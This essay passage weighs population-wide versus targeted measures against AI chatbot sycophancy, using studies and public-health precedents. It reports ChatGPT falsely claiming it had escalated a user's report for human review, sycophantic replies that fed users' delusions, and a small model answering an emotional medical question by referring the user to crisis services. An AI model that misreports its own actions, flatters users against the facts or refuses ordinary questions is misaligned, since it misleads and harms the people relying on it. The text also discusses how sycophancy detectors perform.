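Brooks eventually identified himself as a victim, which is about as reliable a signal as there can be. When he asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI and marked it for human review, which it cannot do. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that when he then wrote to OpenAI's support team, they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. After he complained that his was a serious report of psychological harm, he got a generic message about hallucinations and the thumbs-down button. Several emails later, he still had no sign that anyone with the power to change things had seen his reports.

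A lawsuit over the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. If the allegation is right, a more sensitive detector would not have helped him, because the existing system had already flagged his messages.

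Both cases predate OpenAI's alerts to parents and Trusted Contacts, but human review remains a bottleneck. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it reviews.

Some flags do lead to action. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who, according to a police affidavit, had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which notified the local police in May, and they arrested him that month. The arrest came perhaps two months after the first threat, and the delay could have come from the detector, the reviewers or the FBI.

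OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). With a billion weekly users, that is about one referral for every five million users. OpenAI evidently sets a very high threshold for involving the police, as it should when a mistake could bring armed officers to someone's door. Nobody outside the company knows how many real threats fall below that threshold. For weaker warning signs, OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT more conservative with information that could be misused. Many more false alarms are acceptable with this milder response.

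### Detecting bad replies instead of vulnerable people

A company could also look for sycophancy in the assistant's replies instead of trying to identify vulnerable users. Sycophantic replies are far more common than psychosis, so a larger share of flags would be right. A false alarm is also less serious, because the company can have the model write another reply without treating the user as ill.

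Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested how well a detector can identify sycophancy from the text of a single reply. To collect replies they knew were sycophantic, they first asked 17 models 600 everyday questions, 30 times each. Each question had two defensible answers, such as whether a certain habit is good or bad. If a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, they treated that answer as the model's own opinion. They then asked the question again in a new conversation, in which the user stated a preference for the other side but gave no argument. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it switched sides, since only the user's preference had changed.

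This produced 290,460 labeled replies. The models switched sides between 5% and 56% of the time, and more capable models generally did so less often. The researchers then trained detectors on some of the questions and tested them on others. The detectors received only the reply, not the user's message.

Jiang and colleagues report accuracy mainly as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector scores each reply for how sycophantic it seems, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on how common sycophantic replies are or on the threshold for flagging them.

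The best detector averaged 70.1% across five families of models. It scored 88.1% on replies from Mistral's models, but only 64.9% on OpenAI's GPT models and 59.7% on Google's Gemini. Nearly every detector failed on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the study. Two general-purpose language models that judged the replies without special training averaged 59.0% and 53.6%.

An average of 70% is much worse than it may sound. Suppose the scores of sycophantic and other replies follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC is then tied to $d'$, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, by

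$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An AUROC of 70.1% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.75. If a company set this detector's threshold for 99% specificity, it would catch only about 6% of the sycophantic replies. The hypothetical psychosis detector, with its 90% sensitivity at the same specificity, would need an AUROC of about 99.5%.

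Even so, the higher base rate offsets much of the lower accuracy. If a quarter of replies were sycophantic, in line with Anthropic's figure for relationship conversations, and a detector correctly classified 65% of sycophantic replies and 65% of the rest, 38% of the replies it flagged would be sycophantic. Its flags would be about six times as likely to be correct as those of the far more accurate psychosis detector.

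New models pose another difficulty, because a detector trained on one company's models may miss another's style of flattery. Jiang and colleagues' detectors averaged an AUROC of 66.7% on the model family they were trained on and 59.5% on other families. Performance improved with more varied training data, and a detector trained on nine open models from three families reached an AUROC of 79.5% on GPT models not included in its training data. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that detector would still catch only about 12% of sycophantic replies at 99% specificity.

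The study also found that sycophancy was easiest to detect in the most sycophantic models, perhaps because their flattery is more formulaic. Detection may therefore get harder as developers make their default models less sycophantic.

A company should be able to beat these results with its own assistant. Jiang and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by hiding the user's message from the detector and telling the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a reply, which removed giveaways like "Your preference is valid because". A company has the whole conversation and can train a detector on its own model's replies. Adler's results with the Brooks transcripts suggest that extreme cases may also be easier to detect. But Jiang and colleagues' study covers only reversals of opinion in single replies. Brooks's delusion grew over hundreds of hours, and many of the messages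 might have looked harmless on their own.

### What medicine has managed

Doctors have tried for decades to predict rare psychiatric crises, often using diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital records that a chatbot company lacks. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in PLOS Medicine, combined 53 studies that drew on more than 35 million medical records. The algorithms were good at identifying people who would not go on to die by suicide or be treated for self-harm. But more than half of those who did had been classified as low-risk. Among the people classified as high-risk, only 6% died by suicide, and fewer than 20% returned to health services for self-harm.

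Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine learning predicted no better than the older risk questionnaires. They saw no reason to change the clinical guidelines that advise against using such predictions to decide who gets treatment.

Imprecise predictions can still be useful if the response is gentle. Each month since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program has used health records to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk of suicide. A clinician reviews each of these patients' care and contacts them to offer more help. In a JAMA Network Open evaluation, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) found that patients in the program attended more appointments and had about 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts than would be expected without it, but they found no detectable effect on deaths.

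REACH VET is limited by how few people it selects. Department researchers estimated that the top 0.1% had roughly 30 times the average suicide rate over the following month. Even at that rate, a group that small accounts for only about 3% of suicides, and a perfect treatment for everyone in it would not prevent the rest. The British heart disease project that Rose described had the same limit.

Psychosis is a closer parallel to the delusions in the recorded chatbot cases. Since the 1990s, specialist clinics have treated people, most of them young, who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, such as occasionally hearing a voice. About a quarter of these patients develop a psychotic illness within three years, so the clinics' positive predictive value is reasonably good. But most people who develop psychosis never attend one of these clinics beforehand. *Only a small proportion of patients with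 first episode psychosis come via prodromal services* (Ajnakina et al., 2017) found that about 4% of people with a first episode of psychosis in part of South London had done so.

Murray, David and Ajnakina (2021) argued in *Prevention of psychosis* that clinics seeing so few future patients can't do much to lower the number of new cases. Much as Rose had for heart disease, they called for universal prevention, aimed at causes such as the use of high-potency cannabis.

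A company can scan the conversations of everyone who uses its assistant, so it would find far more of the people at risk than a clinic that waits for referrals. But the clinics' patients are a small group who sought help for worrying symptoms, which is why a quarter of them go on to become ill. When a company screens everyone, the base rate is only 0.07%.

Yung and colleagues (2021), in *The reality of at risk mental state services*, replied that an earlier critique from Murray's group judged the clinics by the wrong standard. They pointed out that the patients are already distressed and asking for help, so treating them is worthwhile even if they would never have become psychotic. They also suggested finding more people through general youth mental health services, such as Australia's headspace centers. Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2021), in *Preventive psychiatry*, favor combining universal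 prevention with help for people at higher risk.

Yung and colleagues' point also applies to some of an assistant's false alarms. A psychosis detector is technically wrong when it flags someone who is merely frightened and has not slept for two nights, but that person could still benefit from a careful reply. No one has measured how many wrongly flagged people are like this and how many are like the novelist, who would not benefit.

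## What does each strategy cost, and who bears it?

A less sycophantic default removes something many users like, and the developer may lose some of those users. Targeting high-risk users leaves most people's assistant unchanged, but the developer has to monitor private conversations to find the people at risk. The people it flags, often wrongly, then bear the heaviest burden.

### What users like about sycophantic replies

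In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than replies that found fault with them. They also rated their trust in the model's competence 6 to 8% higher, their trust in its morality 6 to 9% higher, and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Participants called the AI "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether it had flattered or criticized them, which suggests that few noticed the bias.

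A candid default would probably lose less goodwill than this, because the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was harsher than anything a developer is likely to release. Cheng and colleagues told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

GPT-5 is the best real example of the cost. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a personality such as "candid",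 "quirky" or "friendly".

The memo doesn't prove that less flattery drove people away, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and rivals were improving too. But some users have stayed attached to the old model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a campaign that was still going eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model as an archive, without the training data or methods. He had recently tried a live video conversation with GPT-4o and praised how well it followed his jokes and tone. Following a user's jokes and tone is different from agreeing with him, and a developer might be able to keep that quality while reducing flattery.

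### Does less sycophancy have to mean less warmth?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. On questions with checkable answers, such as those in medical exams, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, which is when users may want warmth most.

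The training process itself might have caused the errors, regardless of tone. To check, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates were at most 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models, and in some conditions up to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagreed about the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on conversations from the same public collection without changing the tone of the original replies. These models often deteriorated as much as the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, a Llama model's score fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. Much of the damage evidently came from the conversations themselves, which had little in common with the test questions.

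Shi and colleagues then used training examples closer to the tests. Uniformly warm training no longer increased sycophancy in any of the three models, but they had little room to get worse because they had already given the sycophantic answer about 94 to 96% of the time before training. Warm training still reduced their scores for honesty under pressure (whether a model sticks to what it otherwise seems to believe) by 9 to 23 points. When the researchers matched the tone to the task, using firm replies for users seeking agreement and warm ones for emotional support, honesty fell by only 6 to 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

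Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues used larger models for their cold comparison, and small models tend to lose skills more easily in retraining. Ibrahim's team leaves open whether examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, could teach a model to be both.

Tests of current large models suggest that an assistant can be firm without being cold. Suppose a user is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to hear that the delay was deliberate. Under the scoring rules of *FIGS*, a benchmark that measures coldness as well as sycophancy, a good reply acknowledges the anger and says that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. *FIGS* compared a standard prompt and an accuracy prompt with a balanced prompt that asked for the same firmness with proportionate warmth. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

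| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold or dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy only | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models that received it, and none became colder. Switching Gemini from the balanced prompt to the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by another 17.5 points but increased coldness by 40.9 points, which seems worse overall. But the researchers tuned the balanced prompt by hand to their own scoring rules and tested it on simulated users, so it may work less well elsewhere.

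A friendly tone might make users more willing to accept a candid assistant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined disputes, sycophancy increased people's trust in the AI's morality and their desire to return less when the replies were friendly. These differences were modest, and the one for returning was barely statistically significant, but they give developers some reason to keep an assistant friendly when they make it more candid.

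### The cost to users who are right

Training a model to resist pressure may also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports tests of this on four small models. The researchers challenged the models' correct answers without giving a reason, and supplied a note with evidence against their wrong ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure made it 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon correct answers to fact-checking questions, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct its wrong answers when it saw the evidence.

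The same training improved both abilities on questions about obscure people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both goals at once reduced the trade-off but did not reliably remove it. Even before this training, all four models were less likely to accept evidence if the user presented it as their own opinion. Overcorrection would therefore harm, among others, people who have knowledge the model lacks and simply state it.

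Large models may mostly avoid this problem. *FIGS* included scenarios in which the user gave good evidence, and all eight models it tested updated properly, even with the accuracy prompt. But a prompt changes a model less than retraining does, so a developer who trains a large model to resist pressure should still check that it updates on good evidence.

### Users who rely on validation

Some people say they need the validation that developers are trying to reduce. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. By a rough count based on emotional words, 10.0% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behavior and 9.5% was negative. Some of the people who valued it were isolated, had mental health problems or were coping with trauma.

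One user assumed ChatGPT was just being agreeable until they told their therapist they suspected they were experiencing domestic violence. The therapist already had a plan for that conversation. The user credited ChatGPT with saving their life and their children's lives, and also used it to get through autistic meltdowns.

If the user's suspicion was right, ChatGPT wasn't being sycophantic, because the facts warranted its agreement. Other users valued hearing that asking for help had taken courage. A candid assistant can still give that kind of support, but not unconditional agreement, which some users also defended. When one person worried about an article describing a divorcing woman whom ChatGPT had flattered and never challenged, another replied that this seemed to be exactly what she needed.

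Forum posts can't show whether such people were better off months later. Users on the same forum also thought isolated people and those with mental health problems were most likely to become dependent on ChatGPT's approval. Noshin and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting validation to the context instead of eliminating it everywhere.

A colder default would hurt isolated users more than people with friends to turn to. A strategy that targets high-risk users could hurt isolated users even more, because it might withdraw validation only from the people who value it most. Under either strategy, the harm depends heavily on what replaces the validation.

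### What does it cost to look for vulnerable users?

A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few people in danger, so all its users lose some privacy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators once looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company now also searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Flagged conversations can reach law enforcement, as the Florida man's threats reached the FBI and the local police. Few people would object in his case, but a novelist whose draft was flagged might well object to a stranger reading it.

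How far this information spreads depends on company policy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists questions for AI companies, including what data they collect about such exchanges and whether they share or sell it.

Monitoring could also discourage people from confiding in an assistant. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have told nobody if she had expected it to alert a relative. If a fifth of users in crisis hid their distress for this reason, a detector that would otherwise catch 90% of cases would catch 72%. The users who hid it would also miss out on a more careful reply.

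Identity checks mostly burden adults the company mistakes for teenagers. Even the hypothetical age detector described earlier, which was correct for 91% of the accounts it flagged, would restrict nine million adults if the assistant had a billion users. Each would have to send a selfie to an outside company or accept the version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers.

A wrongly flagged user may get a condescending reply and a worse answer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to ordinary test questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering the medical question. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and the study used no separate detector, but any system that mistakes worry for a crisis could also leave a frightened patient without an answer.

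People may also resent being treated as ill. One supporter of the GPT-4o campaign, quoted by 量子位, insisted that their loyalty was not stubbornness, delusion or sickness. A false alarm that reached a friend or parent would make the stigma worse, since an apology from the company might not remove that person's suspicion.

OpenAI's reviewers are meant to prevent such mistakes, but checking every flag from the hypothetical psychosis detector would take 22,000 reviewers and cost about $1.4 billion a year, assuming they earn $30 an hour. That is only $1.40 per user, though few companies would choose to spend it. Raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the cost to about $210 million and spare about nine million people a week from having a stranger read their messages.

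### Which costs do companies feel?

Severe harm can bring lawsuits. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A family that sues over a death can show a grave loss and often has a transcript as evidence, whereas people don't sue over smaller harms, such as a chatbot talking them out of an apology. Companies therefore have a strong legal reason to adopt measures they can describe to a judge, such as crisis referrals and alerts to parents. OpenAI announced several of these soon after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. The timing suggests the suit influenced the company, although OpenAI says it had already been working on some of its protections.

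Making assistants less sycophantic for everyone brings no such visible benefit and may reduce use. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt their products and keep using them. OpenAI's record partly supports this. Daily use counted in favor of the flattering April 2025 update in its A/B test, and the Code Orange memo made daily use a target.

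OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That reasoning is reasonable for a user who returns with another spreadsheet, but the measure also rises when someone returns every night to discuss a delusion.

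Companies also have a commercial incentive to reduce sycophancy, because some users dislike it. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the April update's flattery within days, and some participants in Noshin and colleagues' study switched to Claude because they found it less sycophantic. OpenAI also released GPT-5 despite the risk that a less validating model would be less popular.

An outsider can't tell how much money is at stake. The April test compared whole versions of the model, which differed in many ways besides flattery, and Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after a single conversation. Georgetown Law asks companies whether they have compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior affect retention and paid subscriptions. It also asks whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when use grows. The answers would tell us a lot about how hard a company is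 likely to try to reduce sycophancy.

### Do population-wide measures widen inequality?

A population-wide strategy may also benefit some people more than others. Frohlich and Potvin (2008), in *Transcending the Known in Public Health Practice*, argued that such strategies can widen health inequalities because people with more money, education and support are often better placed to benefit. They wanted to supplement these strategies with work on vulnerable populations, meaning groups whose shared social position, such as poverty, exposes them to many risks at once. An assistant's detector, by contrast, flags individuals for a single risk factor.

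McLaren, McIntyre and Kirkpatrick (2010) replied in *Rose's population strategy of prevention need not increase social inequalities in health* that the effect depends on the kind of measure. Measures that rely on individuals to change their behavior tend to favor those with the means to do so, but measures that change living conditions require much less of individuals. In Marmot's villages, advice to boil water helps families who can spare the fuel and time, while a clean supply helps everyone who drinks from it.

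A less sycophantic default protects users without any effort on their part, like a clean water supply, while an opt-in setting leaves the work to them, like advice to boil water. In Noshin and colleagues' study, about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some users had worked out specific wording, such as starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are". These users had already noticed the problem and cared enough to discuss it online. Someone who believes ChatGPT when it calls them a genius has no reason to look for such a setting.

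Suppose vulnerable users come to harm at a rate of 10 in 10,000 and other users at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and that a candid setting would halve anyone's risk. If 2% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others turned it on, the rates would fall to 9.9 and 0.9. Vulnerable users would then be 11 times as likely to come to harm as everyone else, up from 10 times. Making the setting the default would reduce the rates to 5 and 0.5. The ratio would stay at 10, but vulnerable users would be far better protected than if they had to turn the setting on themselves.

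A default setting protects people only while they keep it. If a "friendly" personality also makes an assistant more agreeable, the users who most want validation may be the first to choose it. A developer could avoid this by letting users change the assistant's tone but not its standard for agreeing with them.

Measures aimed at high-risk users can also require effort from them. ChatGPT's router needs no action from the user, but Trusted Contact requires users to nominate someone, which leaves out the most isolated users, who have no one to nominate.

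## When have population-wide measures worked better in public health?

Doctors and governments have sometimes tried both population-wide and targeted measures against the same harm, and their results provide a better comparison than theory alone. Where the population-wide measure did better, people usually had to do little to benefit from it, while most people dropped out of the targeted one before it could help them. Other population-wide measures have failed or even done harm, so the features shared by the successful ones matter.

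### A trial in European schools

The most direct comparison is SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), a randomized trial of suicide prevention that Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues reported in *School-based suicide prevention programmes* (2015). They assigned 168 schools in ten countries, with 11,110 pupils, to four groups. In the first, every pupil took part in Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), about five hours of role-play and lectures on stress, depression and suicidal behavior. In the second, pupils filled in a questionnaire, and mental health professionals invited those who seemed at risk to an interview. The third group trained teachers and other staff to recognize pupils at risk and direct them to help. The control schools put up educational posters.

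| Group | New suicide attempts at 12 months | New severe suicidal ideation at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| YAM for every pupil | 0.70% (14 pupils) | 0.75% (15 pupils) |
| Screening by professionals | about 1% | no significant difference from controls |
| Staff training | about 1% | no significant difference from controls |
| Posters only (controls) | 1.51% (34 pupils) | 1.37% (31 pupils) |

YAM roughly halved both suicide attempts and serious thoughts of suicide, although no difference had appeared at three months. It prevented about one attempt for every 120 pupils in the program. Screening and staff training had no statistically significant effect on attempts. No pupil in any group died by suicide.

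Lustig, Kaess and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk*, counted how many pupils reached each stage of the screening. The questionnaire flagged the 61.9% of pupils who crossed at least one of eleven cutoffs, such as more than five hours of media use a day. Of the 1,314 flagged pupils in the screening schools, 535 came to the interview. The interviewers referred 149 of them for treatment, and about 15 took it up. A year later, 4.1% of flagged pupils in the screening schools had received professional treatment, compared with 3.1% in the control schools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

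SEYLE therefore tested a rather weak high-risk strategy, since a test that flags most of a school does little to single out the pupils at high risk. A more precise questionnaire could solve that problem, but it wouldn't get pupils to their appointments. An assistant's router avoids the attendance problem because the user doesn't have to go anywhere, but a suggestion to call a crisis line still depends on the user making the call.

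The trial also doesn't show that lessons are better than screening for pupils in immediate danger, because pupils who reported current suicidality at the start got urgent help whichever group their school was in. YAM did not clearly do better than screening in a direct comparison, since the difference between 0.70% and about 1% amounts to a few pupils.

A later English trial was less encouraging. In *School-based intervention study examining universal approaches for depressive symptoms*, Deighton, Hayes and colleagues randomized 153 schools with 12,166 pupils to YAM, another mental health program or their usual provision. YAM did not improve depressive symptoms after three to six months. After nine to twelve months, symptoms were slightly worse than in the control schools, by 0.44 points on a 26-point scale. The trial did not test the effect on suicide attempts, so it doesn't contradict SEYLE.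 Many schools never delivered YAM, some because it required staff to leave the room, which broke school policy.

According to Education Business' *Mental health interventions examined in English schools*, the research program behind the trial advised English secondary schools against using YAM until researchers know how to reduce the risk of longer-term harm. It is also unclear whether YAM is good value. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of school-based suicide prevention programmes* (Ahern, Burke and colleagues, 2018) found it the most cost-effective of SEYLE's three programs at preventing suicide attempts, but estimated only a 39% probability that it was cost-effective at a willingness to pay of €47,000.

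### Folic acid in tablets and in flour

YAM requires five hours of each pupil's attention and a school willing to set aside the time. Fortifying flour requires neither, and the evidence that it works is much stronger.

Neural tube defects, such as spina bifida, form in the first four weeks after conception, when many women don't yet know they are pregnant. *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe* describes a 1991 trial in which folic acid, a B vitamin, cut the risk by an estimated 72% when women took it before conceiving. Even with that reduction, treating only women who had already had an affected pregnancy would have prevented fewer than 4% of all cases, because around 95% occur in families with no such history. The other options were to advise all women who might become pregnant to take tablets, or to add folic acid to flour.

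Most European countries chose to advise women to take folic acid. *International retrospective cohort study of neural tube defects* (Botto, Lisi and colleagues, 2005) examined more than 13 million births in 13 areas of Europe and Israel between 1988 and 1998. Rates of these defects stayed flat or kept falling at the same pace as before the advice, regardless of its form or timing. The study may have missed local improvements, but the researchers thought the most likely explanation was that too few women had changed their behavior. Only about 10% of women in Norway took folic acid in 1998, and 6% in Italy in 2002.

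Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Haslam (2026), in *Folic acid before pregnancy*, reports a study in Calabria, southern Italy, where most pregnant women knew about folic acid but only 25.8% had started it at least four weeks before conception. If tablets prevented 72% of neural tube defects among the women who started in time, total cases would fall by about 19%. Even a woman who asks for advice may not get the right answer. Marshall (2026), in *A forgotten supplement*, describes the case of Evie Toombes, who was born with a neural tube defect in 2001 and won a High Court ruling twenty years later. Her mother had seen a doctor before conceiving and left believing that she didn't need folic acid.

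In the Canadian province of Nova Scotia, health authorities promoted folic acid tablets, and flour was later fortified with folic acid. The rate of open neural tube defects was 2.55 per 1,000 births before the tablets were promoted, 2.61 afterward, and 1.17 once flour was fortified. *Reduction in Neural-Tube Defects after Folic Acid Fortification in Canada* (De Wals, Tairou and colleagues, 2007) found that the rate of neural tube defects fell by 46% across seven provinces. NEJM Clinician notes that the regions with the highest rates improved most.

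The United States made fortifying flour with folic acid mandatory in 1998. Williams, Mai and colleagues, in *Updated Estimates of Neural Tube Defects Prevented by Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification*, compared rates of these defects before and after. In the states that also counted cases diagnosed before birth, the rate fell by 35%, from 10.7 to 7.0 per 10,000 births. They estimated that fortification prevents about 1,326 affected births a year and saves about $508 million in lifetime direct costs. With about 4.1 million births a year, that is one case prevented for every 3,100 births. Fortification is a good example of Rose's prevention paradox because it benefits the population, but hardly any mother could know that it had made a difference to her child.

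European countries might gain less than Canada did. Between 1991 and 2011, Europe had about 0.91 cases per 1,000 births, with no downward trend. Fortification lowered Canada's rate from 1.58 to 0.86, which is close to Europe's rate. But a low starting rate doesn't rule out a benefit. The United States started below the European rate, and its rate still fell by about a quarter, according to figures in the same article.

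Fortification adds something to everyone's diet, and Rose thought that anyone who does this must first prove it safe. The main worry was that folic acid could delay the diagnosis of vitamin B12 deficiency, mostly in older people, by hiding one of its signs. American regulators therefore kept the dose low, which also limited the benefit. Britain took much longer to decide. Good News For The UK's *New UK legislation mandates folic acid in non-wholemeal wheat flour from 2026* (2026) reports that fortification becomes compulsory for most non-wholemeal wheat flour this December, 35 years after the trial. Ireland was still consulting on a similar rule in July, according to The Irish Times' *Government proposes fortifying flour with folic acid to reduce birth defects* (2026).

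A universal measure can also miss people. In the United States, 21.6% of women of childbearing age still had folate levels too low for good protection, and rates of neural tube defects remained highest among Hispanic women. One proposal was to prevent about 40 more cases a year by fortifying corn masa flour, which the 1998 rule did not cover. A less sycophantic default similarly protects only the people who use that model.

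### Vaccinating risk groups and vaccinating infants

When a vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that damages the liver, became available in the early 1980s, the United States offered it to people at high risk, including health workers, people who inject drugs, men who have sex with men, and relatives of carriers. *Hepatitis B Vaccination* reports that across industrialized countries, this approach helped the people who got the vaccine but had little or no effect on the disease in the population at large.

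*Hepatitis B Vaccines* explains why targeting people at high risk fell short: they were hard to reach, many caught the virus before being vaccinated, and few completed all three doses. In addition, 30% or more of people with acute hepatitis B had no identifiable risk factor, so even a program that vaccinated every member of every risk group in time would have missed them. Targeting AI protections by medical history would similarly have missed Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, because nothing in their medical histories indicated that they were at risk.

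In 1991, the United States decided to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. The share of toddlers who had completed the vaccine series rose from 68.0% in 1995 to 90.5% in 2016, according to *Prevalence of Hepatitis B Vaccination Coverage and Serologic Evidence of Immunity*. New acute cases fell 82%, from 8.5 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 1.5 in 2007, according to the surveillance report for 2007 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

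Infant vaccination can't explain all of that fall. A baby vaccinated in 1991 was only 16 in 2007, and most acute cases occur in adults. The rate had also been falling since 1985, probably in part because fear of AIDS led people to change their sexual behavior and share fewer needles. *Hepatitis Vaccines* attributes the fall to a broader policy that also covered older children, adolescents and high-risk adults. The fairest test of universal childhood vaccination is the rate of acute cases among children under 15, which fell by about 98%.

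The United States kept the high-risk strategy alongside the universal one. *Prevention of Hepatitis B Virus Infection in the United States*, which sets out the policy as it stood in 2018, recommends testing all pregnant women and giving extra protection to babies whose mothers carry the virus. It also recommends vaccinating every baby from birth, partly to protect those whose mothers weren't tested or got a false negative. A less sycophantic default could similarly protect users whom a detector misses.

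### Less salt in British food

About three-quarters of the salt that British people eat is already in their food when they buy it, so they can't cut their intake much by not adding salt at the table. From 2003, the government's Food Standards Agency pressed manufacturers to use less salt, and it later set voluntary targets for around 80 kinds of food. Companies cut salt gradually so that customers' tastes could adapt. By 2011, bread had about 20% less salt than in 2001.

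*Salt reduction in England from 2003 to 2011* (He, Pombo-Rodrigues and MacGregor, 2014) reports that average salt intake fell by 1.4 grams a day, or 15%. Counseling individuals can achieve more per person. In *Systematic review of long term effects of advice to reduce dietary salt in adults*, Hooper and colleagues (2002) found that people in long-term trials cut their intake by about 2 grams a day and that their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by 1.1 mm Hg. However, they judged the programs too intensive for ordinary primary care. England achieved about two-thirds of that salt reduction across its whole population without requiring anyone to attend counseling.

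How many deaths this prevented is disputed. Between 2003 and 2011, deaths from stroke fell by 42% and deaths from ischemic heart disease by 40%, and He and colleagues argued that lower salt intake had contributed substantially. Among people who took no blood pressure drugs, systolic pressure fell by 2.7 mm Hg even after adjustment for factors such as alcohol, weight, and fruit and vegetables. But the researchers had no measurements of those people's salt intake. Smoking and cholesterol also fell over the same years, and medical treatment improved. MacGregor also chaired the campaign group that had pushed for the policy.

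By a rough calculation, the cut in salt explains a modest share of the fall in stroke deaths. A large pooled analysis by the Prospective Studies Collaboration (2002) found that in middle age, the death rate from stroke roughly halves for every 20 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure. A fall of 2.7 mm Hg would then prevent about 9% of stroke deaths. The cut in salt probably caused only part of the fall in pressure, because a review of trials (He, Li and MacGregor, 2013) found that eating 4.4 grams less a day lowers systolic pressure by about 4.2 mm Hg. At that rate, a cut of 1.4 grams lowers it by 1.3 mm Hg and prevents about 4% of stroke deaths, or a tenth of the actual fall in deaths.

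That would still be a good result from changing some recipes, but treating patients may well have saved more lives. Bajekal and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing recent socioeconomic trends in coronary heart disease mortality in England*, estimated that greater use of medical treatment explained about half of the fall in coronary deaths between 2000 and 2007, and that all the changes in risk factors together explained about a third.

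The salt program also needed continued pressure on industry. In 2011, the government moved to a looser arrangement with industry called the Responsibility Deal. Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that the yearly fall in daily salt intake then slowed from 0.20 to 0.11 grams for men and from 0.12 to 0.07 grams for women.

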